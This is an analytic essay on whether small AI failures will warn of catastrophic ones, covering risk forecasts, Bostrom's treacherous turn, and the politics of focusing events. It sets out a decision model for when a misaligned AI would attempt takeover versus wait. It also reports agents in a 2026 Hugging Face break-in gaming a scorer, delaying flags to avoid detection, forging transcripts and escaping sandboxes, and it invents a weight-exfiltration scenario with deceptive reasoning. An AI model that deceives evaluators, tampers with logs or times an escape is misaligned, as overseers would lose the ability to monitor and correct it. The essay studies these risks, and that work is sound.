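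Christiano's "as early as 2027" is the earliest date at which he takes the risk seriously, and it may be years before the date he considers most likely. He also puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate assumes a policy he hopes to prevent, and it can't be converted to a yearly rate because it has no deadline.

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him accurately but then restates the figure as a chance by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also gives the deadline as 2030, and attributes the figure to an Anthropic "whistleblower". Shortening the period from ten years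 to the end of 2030 raises the annual risk implied by a 10 per cent chance from about 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

### Objections to the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that figures like Hubinger's are vague intuitions presented as measurements. Insurers use a tested method to estimate the odds of a house fire, but there is no validated model for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. The essay therefore concludes that governments should not base costly policies on such estimates.

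The wide range of estimates supports this criticism. The Irish Times reports that a group of nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, while superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' figure comes from a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Even when converted to yearly rates to account for the different end dates, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the newspaper that she considers such predictions guesses. In her book, she writes that she suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but thinks the spread mainly shows that people are clueless.

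Even people who quote a number may share these doubts. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 per cent risk "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford objects that forecasters normally prove themselves by setting a deadline and waiting, which is no use when the forecast is human extinction.

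This objection is much weaker for level 3, because people can observe a disaster with 50 deaths, date it and score the forecasts afterwards. The essay accepts that forecasting is useful in general, and one of its two writers advises LEAP. Doubts about extinction also do not imply doubts about smaller disasters. In the LEAP survey, superforecasters gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the AI experts did.

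Some economists have suggested looking at financial markets, where prices should move if people expect an AI disaster and bet on it. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains why calm markets are weak evidence that people don't expect one. Insurers have too little data to price the risk, and a standards body for the American insurance industry has issued a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many claims. Investors can bet on milder harm, and worries about hacking have helped lift the shares of security companies, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end.

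### The record of earlier predictions

Few of these forecasts have reached their deadlines, but one by the Forbes writer Rob Toews has. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* reproduces his prediction that the first such incident would happen in 2025. Toews wrote that none had yet occurred, at least none publicly reported. He expected an AI system to act in a misaligned way, for example by secretly copying itself to another server, and thought people would probably stop it before it did any real harm.

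In October 2025 traders put the probability of this at 40 per cent. OpenAI's stray file upload, a small level 2 failure, happened that month, so Toews was arguably right about the event, although the upload was much less dramatic than his examples. He was wrong to expect an eye-opening moment in 2025, because OpenAI did not disclose the upload until September 2026. Anyone scoring his prediction in January 2026 from public information about this case would have marked it wrong.

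Forecasts of larger disasters have so far been too high, if they have been wrong at all. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave a 15 per cent chance of a $1 billion AI incident by the end of that year and a 34 per cent chance of one by the end of 2026. By October the figures had fallen to 8 and 25 per cent. Some decline was inevitable because less time remained, but at the rate the April figure implied, the chance for the rest of 2025 should have fallen to about 5 per cent. The traders had therefore not fully adjusted for the months that had passed without an incident. No alignment failure of that size became public in 2025, which is only weak evidence against a 15 per cent forecast.

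Metaculus users' forecasts moved in the opposite direction. Samotsvety's October 2024 report cites their forecast of a 25 per cent chance that an AI disaster would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. A year later, the forecast was 40 per cent. The implied annual risk had doubled, from about 4 to 8 per cent, although no such disaster had occurred. Forecasters may have been reacting to how quickly AI was improving, or a few new participants may have shifted the result because the sample was small. Nobody can say whether the increase was justified until the question closes at the end of 2031.

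## Whether small failures will come before a large one

Most forecasts of a severe AI failure don't specify what will happen before it. In one sense, smaller failures have already come first, since level 2 failures have occurred and no level 3 failure has become public. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test. A system able to cause a level 4 failure might have much larger aims, and researchers disagree about whether its behavior would reveal them while people could still correct it.

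### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a large failure would come without warning. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. Engineers improve them, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

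The argument has three premises:

1. The system has aims that its developers would reject.
2. It understands that if it acts on those aims too early, the developers will retrain it or shut it down.
3. It is able to behave well in the meantime, and does so until it can succeed.

If all three premises hold, good behaviour in tests is no evidence of good aims, because a system with bad aims would behave just as well. The premise about behaving well is probably the hardest to meet, because a company may run a model millions of times and a single slip could expose its bad aims.

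Bostrom also describes a version without early deception. Suppose developers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Then it becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan because the AI had not yet formed it.

In another version, the AI doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that misleads the engineers into trusting the successor more. This version is hard to test, since both good behaviour and visible failures are consistent with it.

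The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* adds that early cooperation can be genuine. A weak agent may gain more by trading with others than by fighting them, and stop trading when it could gain more by force.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as AI systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved. If he is right, a fall in incidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose a year without incidents is 90 per cent likely if alignment training has worked, and 80 per cent likely if models have learned to hide their misalignment. Such a year should multiply the odds that training has worked by only 9/8.

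Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. They also dispute that harm grows in proportion to ability. In their view, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may see nothing unmistakably alarming until it is too late.

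### Acting now or waiting

The opposing argument is that some systems will act before they can succeed. They might act early because waiting is risky, because they misjudge their chances, or because training produced a harmful behavior that involves no strategy.

A simple model covers the case where waiting is risky. Let p₀ be a system's chance of success if it acts now, p₁ its chance if it acts later, and s the probability that its aims survive until then. It acts now if

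p₀ > s × p₁

Suppose the system has a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts now and a 60 per cent chance if it acts later with its aims intact. If the aims have a 5 per cent chance of surviving until then, waiting gives a 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, chance of success, so the system acts now. If they have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, waiting gives a 30 per cent chance of success, so it waits. The two options are equally good when the aims' chance of surviving is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8 per cent.

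*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the closest published version of this reasoning. It suggests that an AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances of success improve. If p(t) is the chance of success at time t and the AI's goals decay at a constant rate δ, the value of waiting until t is p(t)e^(−δt). This is highest when p′(t) ÷ p(t) = δ, so the AI waits for as long as its chances grow proportionally faster than its goals decay. If its chances doubled every year, it would wait as long as its goals had a better than even chance of surviving each year.

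According to the post, the main threat to an AI's aims is further training, which could change them as a side effect. A company might also abandon the model for commercial reasons, though the post suggests this is probably the smaller risk. An AI that understood the training process might try to steer it to protect its aims, which researchers call gradient hacking, but that may be extremely difficult. The order in which an AI gains its abilities matters, because one that could protect its aims before it could attempt a takeover would have little reason to hurry.

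Rival systems make waiting even riskier. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI might act on a slim chance of success if it expected another AI to act first. In the example above, even a system whose aims had a 50 per cent chance of surviving would act now if there were only a 10 per cent chance that no rival would act first, because its chance of succeeding by waiting would be 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 3 per cent.

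The first visible attempt could be a level 3 failure. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several systems attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He says an AI has a "major strategic advantage" if it could cause ten million or more deaths, which is far short of what it would need to take over the world. The published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that abilities this dangerous could appear well before superintelligence.

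A series of failed attempts would not be very reassuring either. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40 per cent.

### What the choice model assumes

The model assumes an idealized agent that has one stable aim, cares whether later versions of itself achieve it, and can estimate its chances of success now and later. It also assumes that a failed attempt is no worse for the agent than doing nothing.

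That last assumption matters a lot. A commenter on the post about waiting argues that an AI which can't overpower the world would more plausibly bargain or trade than attempt a takeover. If honest cooperation would get the AI 10 per cent of what a successful takeover would, an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success is never worth making, however quickly the AI's aims decay. The post's author accepted that the post had left this out.

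Two other commenters disagreed about how rationally an AI would time a takeover attempt. One expected the weakest AIs capable of a takeover to have no strong tendency to reason well about timing, so some would act too early and others would wait too long. The other replied that an AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational, and that weaker AIs would make the reckless attempts. If the second commenter is right, there will be warnings, but they will come from systems unlike the most dangerous ones.

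Uncertainty can also make an AI wait longer. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that an AI would find it hard to verify that the moment to escape had come, especially if people were constantly testing and auditing it. It might need to check further or coordinate with other AIs, and the delay would give people more time to work on alignment.

### The most overconfident system

An AI that misjudges its chances may attack even when waiting would be better. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) simulates a thousand AIs that all plan to attack humanity. Each needs ten years to prepare, but their estimates of that time vary, with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two.

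Most of the AIs estimate fairly accurately when they will be ready to attack, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. In titotal's simulations with a thousand AIs, it most often came after about 3.8 years. The estimates average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about one in a thousand falls below 3.8 years (10 − 3.09 × 2). With only ten AIs, the most likely time was 7.5 years, which is still early. With three, there is a one in eight chance that none attacks before it is ready.

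The assumption that the thousand estimates are independent is doubtful, because companies run many copies of a few models, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. If all the AIs shared 90 per cent of the variance in the estimates, the first attack would typically come after about eight years instead of 3.8. The number of different models therefore matters more than the number of agents.

titotal also simulated companies releasing better models over five years. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an early model that was 7.6 years too optimistic. The result reversed in a version that lasted 50 years, where the preparation an AI needed fell from 100 years to one. The early models were still preparing when a much better one arrived, and that one attacked on time. A sudden leap in ability would also defeat the argument, as titotal accepts. These simulations illustrate the logic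 and can't predict a date, because titotal invented the inputs.

### What July 2026 showed

The Hugging Face break-in fits parts of both arguments. The agents had an aim that OpenAI would have rejected, but it was narrow. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes a commentator named Buckley, who objects to the phrase "gone rogue" because the models had not developed an agenda of their own. No published evidence contradicts Buckley's claim.

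The agents also delayed submitting flags they already had, because they expected the scorer to fail them for obvious cheating if they submitted too early. This is a small-scale version of the reasoning behind a treacherous turn.

In the meantime, however, the agents attacked another company and wrote openly about it. Some falsified records to fool the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. A system trying to deceive people would hardly have left its description of the plan where they could read it.

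Trained habits explain the events better. A model can cheat out of habit without any long-term aim, even when someone is bound to notice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the break-in as a natural result of two known trends, years of cheating on benchmarks and the recent rise in hacking ability, though it rejects attempts to downplay the incident. Smaller failures had also come first. In a discussion of *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, a commenter quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". The employee added that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff tried to patch each escape route.

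None of this refutes Bostrom's argument, which concerns a more capable system with lasting aims. If such a system were already hiding successfully, it would not appear in the record. The July case shows that some misaligned systems reveal themselves early, but not that all of them do.

### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thinks later failures may be better hidden. In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she said the break-in "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Her reason is that the agents were barely trying to deceive people. She thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. She also worries that companies might cover up such problems.

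The details of the falsified records support her. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. More than a dozen worked on one technique, and by the end they could make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The investigators were reading those transcripts, and they spotted the false entries because the agents' trials were small and fairly obvious.

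The agents' work also outlasted them. Cotra says that, according to OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old message board on 19 July and built on its projects. They loaded easier versions of the test programs, which the earlier agents had built but never got the system to use. The choice model may therefore need to consider the survival of a shared project rather than of any one agent, which would raise s and make waiting more attractive.

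Failures could become harder to see even if no model tries to hide them. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that developers retrain a misbehaving AI until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's bad habits are easy to see and 5 per cent are hidden. If retraining removes nine-tenths of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones, the total falls by about 85 per cent, but the hidden share rises from 5 per cent to about a third.

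The reply to Cotra is that monitoring is improving and companies are running many imperfect systems, so visible failures will keep coming. If monitoring caught only 10 per cent of failures and 50 occurred in a year, the chance of missing all 50 would be about 0.5 per cent. Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Further incidents would be bad for safety, but they make a long period without visible failures less likely.

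Events since August have so far favoured the reply. OpenAI had a network escape in September and the secret email scripts in October, and both became public. But neither was nearly as serious or revealing as the July attack, so Cotra could still be right that the July attack was the clearest warning. The calculation also assumes that monitors miss failures independently. If agents shared a single hiding technique, as they tried to on the message board, a monitor that missed one agent might miss them all.

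### Accidents without intent

In both arguments, the cause of a disaster is what an AI is trying to achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow looked for the cause in how a system's parts fit together. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, but together they caused part of the core to melt.

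Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex he meant that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely spread far. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding connections.

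OpenAI's test environment fits this description well. The shared software store connected agents that were supposed to be isolated, and staff who saw the warning signs did not understand how the parts interacted. The coupling was also tight, since the agents took over several clusters within hours of first running commands at Hugging Face.

Perrow's theory fits less well here because the faults at Three Mile Island coincided by chance, whereas the agents were looking for a way through. Suppose an attack has to pass three barriers, and any given point on a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of being open. An attack that tests one random point on each barrier gets through about once in a million tries. An agent that can test 100 points on each has about a 25 per cent chance of getting through. Capable agents therefore make failures that depend on a rare combination of faults much more likely.

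High-reliability theorists, another group of organisational researchers, dispute Perrow's pessimism. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people manage fast, complicated operations with few serious accidents. But those organisations have had decades to learn how their equipment fails, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

### What each theory predicts

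| Theory | Order of failures | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | The dangerous system behaves well until its large failure; any earlier failures come from weaker systems | Incidents become rarer as models improve, then a large one comes suddenly |
| Premature attempts | Failed attempts come first and become more competent | Clusters, because one exposed attempt gives other AIs a reason to hurry |
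| Trained habits | Many small failures, in situations that resemble those in training | Bursts after new models appear, then a decline as developers retrain them |
| Normal accidents | Small failures usually come first because they are more common, but don't build up to a large one | Irregular, and more frequent as companies connect more systems |

Normal accident theory can make small failures look like better warnings than they are. Suppose level 2 failures happen 15 times a year and level 3 failures 0.015 times a year, independently of each other. On average, a thousand level 2 failures would come before the first level 3 failure. But a level 3 failure would be no more likely after the thousandth level 2 failure than after the first, and fixing the causes of level 2 failures might not prevent it.

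Most of the known incidents seem to be trained habits or normal accidents. Many happened in tests that contained a configuration error or an impossible task, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had aims beyond their assigned exercises. For these two kinds of failure, many more level 2 events will probably come before a level 3 event. The record gives much less reason to expect smaller failures first from a system that has lasting aims and waits to act on them, because no one has knowingly observed such a system.

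Investigating the causes of incidents might show which theory is right. Counting incidents won't, since the count would fall whether alignment training or concealment succeeded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what "motives" led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. If investigators kept tracing failures to cheating that training had rewarded, that would support the habit explanation. Finding a single model that had behaved well specifically to avoid retraining would be much stronger evidence for Bostrom's theory.

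## Arguments about whether a failure would change behaviour

Small failures can help prevent a large one only if people act on them. Some writers expect a visible disaster to rein in AI companies, as they believe Three Mile Island reined in nuclear power. Others expect companies to patch the fault and carry on while governments regulate the wrong thing. Most of these arguments predate July 2026 and rely on analogies and political science, because there was little experience with AI to draw on.

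### The hopeful case

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments would restrict AI research after an AI disaster. It responds to the writer David Chapman, who reasoned that they would do little, since they did little about pandemics after COVID-19 killed millions. The post argues that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison because a natural disease leaves nobody to blame except some dull institutions, while after an AI disaster the public could blame a company in an industry that politicians already enjoy attacking. It instead compares such a disaster to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which has not been conclusively linked to any deaths but, on this account, led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build.

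In one scenario, a large technology company sells an agent that is passable at war games but incapable of original research. Customers put it in household devices, infrastructure or weapons, and a group of agents openly turns on people and kills many of them. The victims' families blame the engineers, politicians compete to condemn the company, and the company closes its AI research. Congress then creates an agency like the FDA. None of this requires anyone to understand alignment, because politicians can win votes by condemning the company without knowing why its agents failed.

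A known failure also makes later ones harder to defend in court. Courts deciding a negligence claim usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Once one company's agent has broken out of a test, the next company this happens to will find it harder to argue that nobody expected it.

The post's claim is weaker than its title suggests. The author expects a response like America's to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which brought a new security department and bigger intelligence budgets but also "a war in the wrong country". The author also doubts such a disaster is likely, because an AI able to cause it could probably kill everyone.

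### How events open a policy window

Political scientists have a theory of why some disasters change policy. John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, described policy-making as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people want the government to fix, the policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream includes elections and the public mood. Birkland explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that a window of opportunity opens when someone can attach an available proposal to a problem while the political climate is favourable. Kingdon called people who try to do this "policy entrepreneurs".

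A policy window can open gradually, as when unemployment figures worsen, or suddenly, through a focusing event. Kingdon used that term broadly to cover disasters, a policymaker's personal experience, and symbols that catch on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to events that are rare and harmful, affect a particular community, and become known to the public and to policymakers at the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention an event will draw. He looks for their effects over the following two years.

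Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which try to widen the debate and others to contain it.

This evidence supports the first half of the hopeful case, that disasters attract attention, but has much less bearing on the second half. Birkland's early models measured how much the agenda grew, not what people said about the event. By 2019 he thought he had too readily assumed that disasters teach people about the real problem. He now argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but may not change anything. Over time it becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits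 its own proposals.

Reformers are more likely to succeed after a disaster if they already have a proposal. They try to attach it to the event while the public is alarmed, and their opponents try to slow the process until people start to notice the costs. A commenter on another forum post, discussed below, says that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to get significant legislation passed. If attention lasts about two years, a proposal not yet being drafted when the disaster happens will probably come too late. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan already had a bill on AI audits and incident reports that they could revise. Astral Codex Ten cautions that it may be too soon to credit the break-in for the new version.

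### One person's warning is another's patched bug

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern Branwen objects to the term's circular definition as well as to its use for what he considers "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so anyone who doubts the danger can cite the lack of harm as evidence that they were right.

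Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. It talked about killing people or reporting them to the police. Since it could do neither, many people found it funny and shared jokes and songs about it. Gwern says that Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern thinks the patches left the underlying problem in place, and that the persona spread to other companies' models as transcripts of its conversations entered their training data. He reports particularly striking examples from an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. By then people were used to Sydney, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

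Gwern compares an early attempt at deception by an AI to a small child's threat to kill someone. Adults laugh at such threats because they know nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has similar reason for confidence about AI systems. He also says that accident investigators often find earlier near misses that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad followed, which is called the normalisation of deviance.

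Harmless near misses, like the clean record on level 3 failures, are weak evidence of safety. Even if each near miss had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of getting through ten without a disaster would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

The objection is strongest for failures at levels 1 and 2 of the four-level scale. If an agent had killed 60 people, nobody would dismiss its behaviour as adorable, and the company could hardly call it a minor bug. But a commenter on the LessWrong post points out that small disasters are more likely, and fears that they would not lead to strong rules.

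Gwern complains that people who say they will care once there is a real warning shot seldom specify what it would look like. A company or government could partly remedy this by writing down beforehand which behaviour would lead it to stop using a model. It could still break its promise, but it could no longer claim that the behaviour wasn't what it had meant.

### Whether people need a theory first

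Another sceptical argument is that people learn from a disaster only if they already have a theory that could explain it. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will look for a bad update or a careless contractor, while someone who expects AI systems to pursue unintended goals will look for such a goal. The same event can leave both more confident in what they already believed.

The months before July 2026 offer some support for the view that a failure would not change behaviour. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several events that drew little response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful attacks. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker used Claude and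 ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages without being told to.

The essay suggests that the Hugging Face break-in got more attention because its resemblance to science fiction made it a good story, and because the AI companies themselves stressed that it mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page system card, and small security firms had supplied most of the details of the Mexican attacks.

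The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Chinese and Mexican cases were misuse and, according to a footnote in the essay, OpenAI's agents showed a more serious skill by discovering a previously unknown software flaw. Even so, the essay makes it hard to believe that facts alone determine the response. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise found few people ready to acknowledge the break-in's implications in the days after it became public.

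Optimists can reply that the necessary theory may be very simple. Anti-nuclear activists had spent years warning of a meltdown before Three Mile Island, so Americans understood its significance when it happened. Films have given the public a crude idea of machines that escape human control, which may be enough for people to recognise a serious failure, though probably not enough for them to choose a good remedy.

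### Why companies might carry on

Companies have practical reasons to treat each failure as a special case. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that companies did not take models offline after seeing them plan to steal their own weights, and instead said that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or had misbehaved only because the test was contrived. Either explanation may be correct in a given case, but a company that always accepts one or the other will keep using its models until one of them can steal its own weights outside a test.

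Companies also have a financial reason to carry on after a failure. Suppose a month's pause would cost a company $3 billion, and carrying on has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society is better off if the company pauses. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it does better to carry on. If a failure raised its estimate of the risk to 3 per cent, its expected loss would be $1.5 billion, still less than the cost of pausing. Liability therefore gives companies less incentive to prevent the largest disasters than the hopeful case implies.

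In August 2026, the newsletter Interconnects AI acknowledged that OpenAI had delayed its latest models after the break-in, but doubted that the caution would last, given the pressure to increase revenue.

Competition also discourages pausing, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one. Some commenters on the LessWrong post expect the same problem between countries. One thinks a disaster might shut down the most advanced projects while others start abroad or in secret. Powerful AI would then arrive later but with a lower chance of being aligned.

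How far this undermines the hopeful case depends partly on hardware. Rules would achieve little if anyone could build a dangerous AI on an old laptop, but if it takes specialised chips that only very large companies can afford, governments have few firms to watch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a forum discussion, accepts that a narrow supply chain would help, just as the difficulty of obtaining uranium and building centrifuges helped limit nuclear weapons. But he points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes its owners richer, so countries and companies have a reason to keep improving it right up to a danger point that nobody can locate in advance.

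Companies might still respond effectively together, even if one slowing down alone would not work. If an event frightened all the leading companies at once, each could slow down without falling behind. Another commenter in that discussion suggests that an agreement to do so might give safety researchers a couple of extra years, even without new laws.

### COVID-19 as a practice run

The discussion followed a post by Nate Soares, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, to push governments to adopt sensible policies on biological risk. He saw this as a rehearsal for AI. One goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. By 2022 he thought the effort had achieved approximately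 nothing.

He argues that gain-of-function research is an easier problem for governments than AI. It often depends on public money and, in his account, has little support beyond a few researchers who find it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not deal with gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed tens of millions, he sees little reason to expect them to deal with AI after a smaller shock.

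Critics replied that governments sometimes do respond well. They cited the Y2K bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, where people acted before the feared disaster. A commenter who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain said the policy had been easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any problem governments have solved, so a good record on easier ones is not enough.

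This argument is weak where it assumes that biological risk was the easier case in every way that matters. Biological risk had less money behind it, but the origin of COVID-19 remained in dispute, so people did not agree that any particular laboratory was to blame. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* adds that widespread misinformation and political polarisation accompanied the pandemic. Preparing for pandemics also requires visible public spending, and Congress dropped $30 billion of it from one bill. Restrictions on AI companies would have an economic cost, but it would not appear as a line in the budget. COVID-19 is therefore a single, imperfect comparison. It is good evidence that mass death doesn't guarantee reform, but weak evidence about what would happen if people agreed that an AI company was responsible.

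One commenter had opened a prediction market on whether a prominent event would cause mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. It stood at 7 per cent. That figure is the chance of such an event multiplied by the chance that researchers would react to it, so if traders thought a suitable event was 50 per cent likely, they put the chance of a reaction at about 14 per cent.

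### Strong responses in the wrong direction

A disaster could also provoke a forceful response that does little for alignment. One commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expects Congress to ban or require things by criteria that make sense to Congress. The rules might accidentally outlaw promising safety methods, and might also lead engineers to stop asking whether a project is right once it is legal. Another commenter fears that the public would lose access to powerful chips while AI companies and armed forces continued as before.

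The event could even increase investment. Breaking into a well-defended company shows that an agent is very capable as well as dangerous, and a government might decide that it needs such agents before its rivals get them. An article in Lawfare uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise its products. The article claims that OpenAI presented the break-in in the most flattering way available, but not that the company staged it.

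Optimists accept much of this. The LessWrong post predicts many counterproductive measures, but argues that even clumsy rules would heavily burden AI research and slow it down. A five-year delay, for example, would help if researchers used it to solve alignment problems, but would help much less if the rules had driven AI research to places with weaker safeguards.

### The conditions for a response

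The two sides agree more about what makes a response likely than about whether one will come. Soares's critics list several conditions, including harm concentrated in time, personal danger to decision-makers, a good political narrative, influential advisers and an available remedy. The LessWrong discussion adds agreement on the cause and someone to blame. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* adds a credible source that says the event matters. Birkland's work implies that these conditions can change, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields.

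Much of the disagreement may be about whether every condition is necessary. If there are five conditions, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, the probability of a response is about 17 per cent if all five are required (0.7⁵) and about 84 per cent if any three are enough. Sceptics tend to argue as if one missing condition would prevent a response, whereas optimists assume that a strong condition can make up for a weak one. If Three Mile Island really did change nuclear regulation, it supports the optimists on this point, because it had no clear death toll.

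### Two invented failures

Suppose a railway uses an agent to schedule maintenance and scores it on punctuality. The agent records brake inspections that never took place so trains can leave on time. Two trains collide and 64 people die. A signal had also failed, and a contractor had been falsifying inspections for years. After 16 months, the investigators still disagree about whether the agent's false entries made any difference. If they did, this was a level 3 alignment failure.

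In the second case, a model doing routine work at a frontier lab copies 5% of its weights to a rented server before staff stop it. In its reasoning over three weeks, it wrote that it was giving evaluators the answers they wanted so that nobody would retrain it before it could leave. The company publishes the records, and two outside teams confirm them. This case is level 2 because nobody is hurt.

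| Condition | Rail crash | Stopped escape |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, visible harm | 64 deaths in one morning | None |
| Agreed cause | No | Yes |
| Someone to blame | The railway, the contractor, the signal's maker or the AI company | The AI company |
| Credible source | Investigators who disagree | The company and two outside teams |
| Available remedy | Stricter versions of existing rail rules | No proven way to make the model safe |
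| Interests | Politicians gain by acting | The company loses revenue by acting |

The crash fits Birkland's definition far better than the escape does, because the crash is rare, deadly and known to everyone at once, and the escape doesn't meet his criterion of harm. The escape would fit Kingdon's broader definition better, since a striking sentence from the model's reasoning could become a symbol. But Kingdon's theory also predicts that policy after the crash would draw on the proposals most readily available. These would concern brakes, signals and contractors, so a legislature could pass a tough law with no provisions on how companies train AI.

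The LessWrong post doesn't clearly rank the crash and the escape. The mechanism it describes depends on public anger at an AI company. The crash makes people angry but gives them no definite company to blame, while the escape involves a definite company but doesn't provoke the anger. Gwern's argument suggests that people could dismiss either event. They could call the crash a maintenance scandal and cite the escape as proof that monitoring works, since staff caught the model in time.

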